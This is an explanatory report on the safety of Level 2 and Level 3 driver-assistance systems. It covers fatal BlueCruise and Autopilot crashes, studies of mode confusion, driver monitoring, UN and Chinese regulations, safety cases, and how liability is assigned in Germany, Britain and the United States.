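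On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the Ford was travelling at 74 mph and that its driver had been looking at the car's display just before the impact. Eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3.16 am, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 and killed both their drivers. That crash happened in roadworks with a 45 mph speed limit, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. Investigators found no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before either impact.

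Jacobs writes in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that BlueCruise's cruise control stops responding to stationary objects above 62 mph. This keeps the car from braking for bridges and roadside signs. At those speeds, the car depends on the driver and on its separate emergency braking, which may not act in time.

The NTSB (2026) concluded on 31 March that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It found that drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and could set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph, they could set it to 65. The braking distance from 65 mph is more than twice that from 45, and at 65 the cruise control no longer responds to stationary cars.

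In its letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, reduce the speeding that the system permits and improve its monitoring of drivers. Besides these design problems, the NTSB listed drunk driving among the safety issues it had identified. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* explains that NHTSA has upgraded its own investigation to an engineering analysis of 129,222 cars, a required step before any recall.

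A similar crash happened in China in October 2025, when a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driver assistance on an expressway in Jiangxi Province ran into the back of a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane. The crash killed a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the car had not detected the trailer and that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 433 metres in that time. The official investigation found that the primary causes were the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system.

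| Crash | Road | What the car hit | What investigators found about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Highway with junctions | Crossing lorry | Hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Highway with crossing traffic | Crossing lorry | Hands off for up to eight seconds |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Motorway | Stationary car | Looking at the car's display |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Motorway with roadworks | Two stationary cars | Overreliance; no braking or steering |
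| Jiangxi, 2025 | Motorway | Broken-down semi-trailer | Hands off for about 13 seconds |

A map could have kept Autopilot off in the first two cases. In the other three, the road was the right type but had a stationary vehicle on it, which can happen on any motorway. A rule against using the system in roadworks might have helped in Philadelphia, if the car had been able to identify them.

### Losing track of what the car is doing

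Mode confusion becomes more likely when one car has several systems that require different things of the driver. She may think the car is steering when it is only keeping its distance, or that she is allowed to look away when she isn't.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise three studies of the Tesla Model S on real roads. One researcher recorded her own driving for six months and found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The automation lever sat just below the indicator lever, so several times she sped up when she meant to change lanes. In another study, participants thought the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving it themselves. Often they realised only when the researchers told them or when the car did something they didn't expect. None of this confusion led to a dangerous situation in the studies.

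For their tests, van der Ploeg and colleagues chose the BMW 740d because it offered everything from manual driving to a Level 3 system for traffic jams. They adapted a method for finding hazards in systems that are working as designed. First they used the car's manual to list the modes, the conditions for each and the possible changes between them. For two of these changes, they drew a diagram of every signal between car and driver and considered what would happen if someone missed or misread it. Then they drove the car on motorways around Düsseldorf to see which of these problems occurred.

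The first change was from hands-on to hands-free assistance. The dashboard shows when the hands-free mode is ready, and the mode starts when the driver lets go of the wheel. The researchers had expected the car to switch by itself, because the manual says it offers the mode automatically when the conditions are right. Letting go is therefore correct only when one small symbol is showing. The steering wheel should also have had green lights in both modes, but during the tests it lit up only for takeover requests, even though the researchers had turned the lights on in the settings.

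The second change was from Level 3 back to manual driving. In one test, the Level 3 system started in slow traffic. Within seconds the traffic sped up, and the car prompted the driver to take over. He was already in the middle of his lane with a growing gap in front, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor. The car did not accelerate because he was touching the wheel too lightly for it to register his grip.

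The car was following the United Nations rule on holding the wheel, but the researchers suggest it could have prompted the driver to grip the wheel. Other drivers in the tests didn't have this trouble, because they didn't urgently need the pedals and took hold of the wheel first.

In another test, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed a message that the Level 3 system was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder. When the request to take over followed, he responded quickly because he happened to be watching the road. A driver who was reading might have missed the message. In the tests, the Level 3 system handed all the driving back to the driver, though someone who had switched to it from Level 2 might expect the car to return to Level 2.

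The tests show that even people who have studied the manual can have these misunderstandings, but not how often owners would have them or how many would lead to a crash, since van der Ploeg and colleagues did not calculate the risk. They examined only two changes of mode in detail and acknowledge that they cannot find every trigger. The accelerator problem appeared only because the traffic happened to speed up just after the system started.

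Manufacturers find such problems too. In Ford's 2019 trials, more than half the participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed the car would correct a drift out of the lane, according to Jacobs. In an earlier trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80 per cent of participants missed important warnings when the system disengaged. Ford redesigned its displays and messages before releasing BlueCruise. It told The Wall Street Journal (*Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*) that neither customer feedback nor its research since the launch showed any sign of confusion.

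### Do Level 2 systems reduce crashes?

The most careful comparisons come from American insurers. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with and without Level 2 systems. They found little evidence that the systems prevented crashes beyond those that features such as emergency braking already prevented.

This does not prove that the systems have no effect, because such studies generally compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it. Suppose a quarter of a driver's crashes would happen on motorways, she uses the system for half her motorway driving, and it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would happen while it is on. Her total number of crashes would fall by only 2.5 per cent. To distinguish that drop from chance at the usual 95 per cent level, researchers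 would need about 12,000 crashes in each group of cars. But a large reduction in total crashes should have been easy to detect, and these studies did not find one.

Manufacturers prefer to publish the distance their systems have driven. Ford's customers have covered a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. When the total was just over half a billion, Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology was safer than unassisted driving if drivers paid attention.

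The safety comparison depends on the type of road. At the 2024 American death rates given earlier, half a billion miles of driving would result in about six deaths on an average mix of roads and about three on interstates.

Ford had by then reported three fatal crashes in which it suspected that its automation was on. If those include San Antonio and Philadelphia, at least four people died. Four deaths would put BlueCruise's death rate a third below the average for American driving, but 40 per cent above the average for interstates. The interstate rate is the fairer comparison because BlueCruise works on highways, but four deaths are too few to show whether it is more dangerous. If its true rate equalled the interstate average, four or more deaths would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

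Road type explains only part of the difference. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or complicated roadworks, in which case the hardest miles count as human driving. The national average also includes motorcycles, old cars without emergency braking, and drunk drivers.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Since 2021, Ford has reported 32 crashes in which it suspected its automation was on. In a separate set of about 2,000 driver complaints, it counted roughly three dozen crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. The NTSB points out that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often don't know they have a crash to report. It has asked NHTSA to require that new cars record whether the system was on and what warnings it gave, and that they notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

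A manufacturer could get a much better answer by giving a free trial of its Level 2 system to a randomly chosen half of its buyers and counting all the crashes in both groups, on every road and in every mode. The two groups would be alike in their roads, cars and driving habits, so a difference in crashes too large to be chance would come from having the system. The trial would need many buyers, but large carmakers have them. Ford equipped more than two million vehicles with BlueCruise or some of its features in 2025.

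### Watching the driver

Older systems checked attention by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel. Some drivers hung a weight on one side of the wheel to imitate a hand. A camera pointed at the driver's face is harder to fool, though Koopman notes that people have tried wearing sunglasses or holding their phones above the wheel so that they seem to be looking at the road.

The NTSB found that BlueCruise's driver-monitoring camera could miss glances away from the road and couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight.

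If a camera triggers a warning only after a driver has looked away for five seconds, she could look at her phone for four seconds and the road for one, and repeat this for the whole trip without a warning. Her eyes would be off the road 80 per cent of the time, and at 74 mph she would travel 132 metres during each glance at the phone. The NTSB therefore wants systems to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period.

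Even a perfect driver-monitoring camera measures only where the driver is looking. She can look straight at a stationary car while thinking about something else and expecting her own car to brake as usual.

The car's response to inattention matters as much as detecting it. Koopman recommends that the car warn the driver, drive more cautiously until she is attentive again, and stop somewhere suitable if she doesn't respond. Even slowing down would help in a car like the Mach-E, whose cruise control responds to stationary vehicles again once the car slows to 60 mph. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared would bring it down from 74 mph to that speed in about six seconds.

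A lockout gives drivers a reason to heed the warnings. China's new standard requires the system to lock drivers out for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). The commuter spends 24 minutes on the motorway, so she would have to drive the rest of the way along it herself. That is a sensible penalty if she keeps checking her phone, but less suitable if she keeps nodding off, because she would have to do all the driving while still sleepy. The car should also tell a sleepy driver to stop and rest.

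### Enforcing the domain

Limiting a system to certain types of road is technically simple. The car compares its position with a map, as BMW's hands-free mode does, and prevents the driver from turning the system on where the road has junctions. Where a motorway runs beside an ordinary road, satellite positioning alone is not enough, because an error of a few metres could place the car on the wrong one.

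Enforcing the limit is harder when the car leaves the domain. If the system switches off the moment the motorway ends, a driver who isn't watching suddenly has to take over a car that nobody is steering. The system therefore has to warn the driver early and switch off gradually, which brings a Level 2 car closer to what the rules already require at Level 3.

Even if a car blocks partial automation on ordinary roads, where a manufacturer might argue that it helps drivers, the car can keep its emergency braking and lane warnings on every road. These don't take over the steering and speed for long stretches, so they give the driver much less reason to stop watching.

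Koopman argues that limits should be obvious to an ordinary person, and that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. He offers no crash figures, and which car is more dangerous must depend on how many red lights the car misses and how many of those the driver also misses. Still, his argument is a good reason for a manufacturer to hold back a new function until it works very reliably, or to make sure drivers know they have to do that task themselves.

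### The new rules

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 171 requires a car with a Level 2 system to check that the driver remains engaged and to warn her if she doesn't. The United States has no federal performance standard for these systems, so Ford could let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

China's first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The industry ministry describes its requirements for the operating domain, driver monitoring and the information manufacturers give users as stricter than those in the UN regulation, and the standard adds specific track tests. It sorts systems into those that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. According to Gasgoo, systems that follow a route may change lanes and enter slip roads by themselves but must disengage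 before junctions.

This deals directly with crossing traffic, as long as the car knows where the junctions are. In town, though, control could change every few hundred metres, and each time the driver could lose track of whether they or the car is driving.

The steering wheel must also detect the touch of skin, which a hanging weight can't imitate, and sensors in the cabin must monitor what the driver is doing. In the Jiangxi crash, a car with such equipment would have had 13 seconds to detect that nobody was holding the wheel, warn the driver and begin to slow down. Whether that was enough would have depended on how soon the car gave the warning and how hard it braked.

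The standard applies to new models that seek approval from January. About 61 million passenger cars in China already had Level 2 systems by August 2026. A software update could add a lockout or a map limit to many of them, but it can't add a camera or a touch-sensitive wheel.

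## Approving the design and deciding who is responsible

Before a carmaker can sell the commuter's Level 3 motorway system in Europe, an approval authority has to judge the whole arrangement: the car, its limits, the chime at 8.38 and the commuter with a report in her lap. If the car later hits somebody, a court or an insurer has to judge it again and decide who pays.

### A safety case for the motorway system

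A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an argument that explains why the evidence is good enough.

Suppose a system's domain is limited to rain of no more than 2.5 millimetres an hour. The claim is that the system never keeps driving in heavier rain without asking the driver to take over. The argument is that it issues a takeover request when its rain sensor measures 2.0 millimetres an hour, and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.4. The evidence is 500 hours of sensor readings taken beside an accurate gauge. A reviewer should ask whether any of those readings were taken behind a lorry throwing up spray. A single reading of 1.9 in rain of 3 millimetres an hour would disprove the argument, even if the car had never crashed.

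The whole drive needs at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts only inside its domain | Attempted starts on both sides of every limit; records of where customers' sessions began | A start on a slip road |
| It drives safely there | Simulated, track and road tests; rates of near misses in service | A common kind of cut-in that careful drivers survive and the car doesn't |
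| It notices the edge of the domain | Trials with unreported roadworks, worn lane lines, dirty lenses and failed sensors | A drive that continued past the edge with no request |
| It gives the driver enough time | Takeovers by owners, some of them tired, after long uneventful drives | More late or dangerous takeovers than the manufacturer predicted |
| It copes when nobody responds | Unanswered requests on every type of road in the domain, including after faults | A stretch of road with nowhere acceptable to stop |

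The first claim is false if the system starts even once on a slip road, because the domain excludes slip roads altogether. Careful drivers sometimes crash too, so one crash doesn't refute the second claim. For claims of that kind, the manufacturer has to say in advance how many failures would count against the claim. Otherwise it can dismiss each failure as bad luck.

The fifth claim also provides a backup for some failures of the fourth, since the car may still stop safely if the driver gets too little time to take over. It provides none if the third claim fails. If the car doesn't detect that cones have closed its lane, it neither issues a request nor begins a stop, and given the results of the racetrack test, a reviewer shouldn't count on the commuter to look up from her report. A reviewer short of time should therefore spend most of it on the third claim.

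### One source of harm in numbers

An estimate can show whether the claims add up to something acceptable. This one covers only takeover requests that the driver misses, and its inputs are assumptions. The system makes one request an hour, drivers miss 0.3 per cent of them, and one in 10,000 of the resulting stops harms somebody:

1 × 0.003 × 0.0001 = 0.0000003, or 3 harmful outcomes in 10 million hours.

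The American interstate figure of 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles gives a human benchmark for the same kind of road. At 60 mph, that is 3.4 deaths in 10 million hours. If "harmful" means fatal, the estimated rate of 3 harmful missed requests in 10 million hours would be almost nine-tenths of the human death rate, before counting crashes while the car was driving normally. If it means any injury, the same rate would be less than 1 per cent of the human injury rate, based on the 2013 figure for all American roads. The same estimate can therefore look alarming or trivial if a safety case doesn't define harm.

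The three inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the answer. They differ in how far wrong they could be.

| Change to the estimate | Harmful outcomes in 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 2.5 requests an hour, as on the commuter's 24-minute drives | 7.5 |
| Drivers miss 8 per cent of requests, like the four people out of 49 at the racetrack | 82 |
| One stop in 400 causes harm | 75 |

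The car can count its requests, so the manufacturer will know the first input within weeks of the launch. It can also count the missed requests. Harm per stop is the least known input, and it could easily decide the result. In the earlier example of a car that stands for ten minutes in a busy lane, 250 drivers have to avoid it. If one stop in 10,000 ends in harm, each driver has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of failing to avoid the car. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, one stop in 400 would end in harm, as in the table's last row. To show directly, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one stop in 10,000 ends in harm, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 harmless stops, which would take 10 million hours of driving at the assumed rates.

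Multiplying averages can also hide a connection between the inputs. Suppose nine requests in ten come at easy moments, when drivers miss 0.1 per cent and one stop in 100,000 causes harm. The tenth comes in a sudden downpour, when they miss 2.1 per cent and one stop in 1,100 causes harm. Averaged over all requests, drivers still miss 0.3 per cent and one stop in 10,000 still causes harm. But stops are now most dangerous when drivers are most likely to miss the request, so the real total is about 19 in 10 million hours. A manufacturer avoids this mistake by estimating the risk separately for each cause of a request.

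Harm can also follow from the 99.7 per cent of requests that drivers do answer. If one answered request in a million led to harm, because the driver swerved without looking, that would add 10 harmful outcomes in 10 million hours, more than three times the original estimate.

### What Level 3 cars have shown in service

Measurements from real driving should replace these assumptions, but almost none are public for Level 3 cars. No manufacturer appears to have published the hours its system has driven along with the number of takeover requests, missed requests and crashes.

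American crash reports don't fill the gap, because nobody can calculate a crash rate from them unless someone also publishes the distance or time driven. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting reports on both automated and Level 2 systems for another three years, with simpler requirements.

The fleets were also too small. Suppose 10,000 owners each used a congestion-only system for 59 hours a year, the figure calculated earlier for a regular commuter. Together they would use it for 590,000 hours. A year without a harmful outcome would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about 51 in 10 million hours, a limit 17 times the estimate above. The lack of publicised disasters therefore does not show whether Level 3 is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

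Near misses can provide evidence sooner. The European Commission has tested possible warning measures on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a list of documents from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. But the measures would still need to be tested on automated cars, which may crash for reasons that don't show up as a short following distance.

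### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Two new sets of United Nations rules make the safety case central to approval. They have the same technical content but different legal force.

The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation is a template, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin putting some or all of it into national law and must notify the others if it decides it can't.

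The second is UN Regulation No. 185, under which one country's approval counts in the others that apply it. It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under both, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, submit a safety case, and monitor its cars after sale. The car must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase from the January draft quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

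That benchmark is stricter than an average. The interstate death rate includes crashes involving drunk drivers, which account for about three in ten American road deaths. If the share is similar on interstates, leaving those deaths out lowers the benchmark from 3.4 to about 2.4 in 10 million hours, which is below the estimate of 3 for missed requests. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales faced the same choice and considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low.

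The new rules set different requirements for features that need a fallback user ("ADSF-1") and those that don't ("ADSF-2"), according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by Autocrypt, a company that sells vehicle security software. With an ADSF-1 feature, the car must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' name for a safe and controlled state.

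The details of the handover are still unsettled. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes to both texts, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would make explicit that the car must cancel the handover and begin its fallback if the driver is not "suitably engaged" by the end of the time allowed. Another would let the car reduce its steering gradually as she takes control, and increase it again if she is driving dangerously. A third would have the car switch off any film or game it had allowed her to watch or play.

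The same group wants to redefine "suitably engaged". The driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and respond appropriately to the handover. These requirements would replace touching the wheel. They are a better test of readiness but harder to measure, and the manufacturer would have to justify what it counts as an appropriate response.

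### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The new standard requires the car to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person.

A manufacturer must pass three checks, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Reviewers assess the company's ability to manage safety and then audit its safety documents. Independent testers confirm the results in simulation, on a track and on the road. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, and the manufacturer must state the system's limits on dashboards, on websites and in the manual.

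Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the June draft, which required a safety case built from claims, arguments and evidence. The draft barred Level 4 systems from relying on remote staff for the driving task. Models already approved would have had until 1 August 2028 to comply.

The standard doesn't apply to automated parking, so it wouldn't cover the commuter's other system. The industry ministry began consulting on a separate parking standard in October 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

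### Safety cases and fixed tests

A simpler rule would set the same tests for every car and approve the ones that pass. Anyone could check the result, and a small manufacturer would know what it had to do. UN Regulation No. 157 tends toward this approach, with its ten-second takeover period and its table of detection ranges.

Passing a few runs is weak evidence about rare failures. A car that completes 20 track runs without a mistake could still, at 95 per cent confidence, fail as many as one run in seven. Engineers can also design for the test. Volkswagen did this deliberately with diesel engines that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. A company can also mislead a regulator unintentionally, by practising the published test in which another car cuts in more than it practises other cut-ins.

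The new rules therefore depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on pass marks. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates this in March, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case can deal with the particular car. If a motorway system will run on a long bridge with no hard shoulder, the reviewer can ask what happens there, even if no standard test includes a bridge.

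The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as a paper exercise. A reviewer of a car's safety case can fall into the same habit, particularly when the document is thousands of pages long and the manufacturer understands the software much better than the authority does.

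Parts of the United Nations texts make the reviewer's job harder. The United Kingdom has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment method, and assessment methods with no matching requirement. Japan has also raised the problem that engineers have difficulty working out why an end-to-end model made a decision, or reproducing that decision afterwards. Both matter when explaining why the model won't make the same mistake again.

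China's combination of a safety case and independent track tests seems better than either method alone. A track test can reveal that a safety case is wrong, although it can't prove that a car is safe. The manufacturer should not know every test in advance.

### One drive under three legal systems

Approval doesn't settle who is responsible after a crash. That depends on the country, on the moment, and on whether the question is compensation for the victim or punishment. Here is the commuter's drive again, with a crash at each stage:

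| Moment | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10, before the system starts | She is the driver | She is the driver | A victim can sue her for negligence |
| 8.25, while the car drives | She is still legally the driver but may look away | Prosecutors can't charge her for the way the car drives | A victim's best claim is probably against the manufacturer |
| 8.38, after the request | She must take over without undue delay | Her immunity lasts until the transition period ends | A jury would ask whether her response and the time she had were reasonable |
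| After a missed request | She is probably at fault | She can be responsible as a driver again | A jury could divide the blame |

In **Germany**, the Road Traffic Act requires a car's keeper, usually its owner, to compensate people the car injures, even if nobody was at fault. This applies whether a person or an automated system was driving, and the keeper's insurer pays. The act doubles the maximum compensation when an automated system was driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. If the car was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

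The driver is separately liable unless she shows that she was not at fault. The act allows her to turn away from the road while the system drives, as long as she stays alert enough to take over on request or when the need is obvious. At 8.25 she can defend herself by showing that she used the system as intended. If she had missed a request, she would need a good reason, such as a sudden illness. The car must record the time of each change of control and each takeover request, so she doesn't have to rely on her memory.

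Great Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government planned to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027. Under the act, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while an authorised system drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

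Her immunity continues after the chime until the end of a set transition period. If she does nothing, she then loses it, although the act also requires the car to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. These two rules fit together awkwardly, because a driver may become answerable for a car just as it begins a manoeuvre that she isn't controlling.

In Britain, a 2018 act makes the insurer pay compensation when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. If the commuter herself is hurt, she can claim from the car's insurer, unless the accident happened entirely because she started the system when she shouldn't have. In Germany, keeper liability generally doesn't cover injuries to the person operating the car, so she would probably have to prove a case against the manufacturer or rely on her own accident cover.

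**The United States** leaves most of this to state law and juries. A victim can sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective design or an inadequate warning. To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which usually requires expert witnesses. Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to Level 3 cars.

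States disagree on who is operating the car. Florida's traffic law generally treats an engaged automated system as the operator, while California's statute names the person in the driver's seat. On a drive across the country, that person's legal status could therefore change from passenger to operator at a state border. Neither definition determines who pays for an injury.

### Shared blame in Benavides v. Tesla

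The best-known American verdict concerns a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and so had overridden the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways and then let people use it elsewhere. The NTSB had criticised the same failing after the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach.

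In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and put most of the blame on McGee. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

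Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups argue that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. American courts have resisted that kind of argument before. In 1932, a court held the owners of tugs without working radios liable for cargo lost in a storm, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. If common practice set the legal standard, an industry could lower its duties by agreeing to leave out a safeguard.

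The objection to the punitive damages is easier to defend. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but the $200 million punitive award is already well below the limit if it is based on the victims' whole loss.

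If the verdict stands, a warning to pay attention may not protect a company that could have prevented foreseeable misuse and chose not to. Manufacturers will not be liable every time a Level 2 driver looks away, since the verdict came from one jury considering the facts of one case.

### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator protects the system's reputation by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

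The rules for Level 2 give her argument some support. Under UN Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, a system may be unable to follow every traffic rule, and the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". According to the next paragraph, the better a system is, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver, but still relies on that driver to make up for the system's weaknesses.

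Manufacturers reply that the driver chose to use the system, received warnings and could have prevented the crash. In Benavides, Tesla maintains that driver error, not the design, caused the crash, as CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. Making the manufacturer always pay might also lead some drivers to supervise even less.

McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he was pressing the accelerator while looking at the floor, which would have been dangerous in any car. Elish's argument applies much better to a driver who has three seconds to realise that her car isn't braking for a queue, after it has braked correctly a thousand times. In each case, it is useful to ask whether an ordinary person in that seat could have prevented the crash in the time available. If most people couldn't have, blaming the driver does nothing to prevent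 another crash.

At Level 3, the problem arises at the end of the time budget, when the driver should have taken over. A commuter who wakes up in a stationary car that a van has hit from behind will have to explain why she missed the request. She may believe that the chime never sounded. The evidence is in the car's records, which the manufacturer may control. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets courts order manufacturers to hand over complete driving records when they need them to establish the cause of a crash, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Without this power, the driver would have to rely on the company she is accusing for the data she needs to prove her case.
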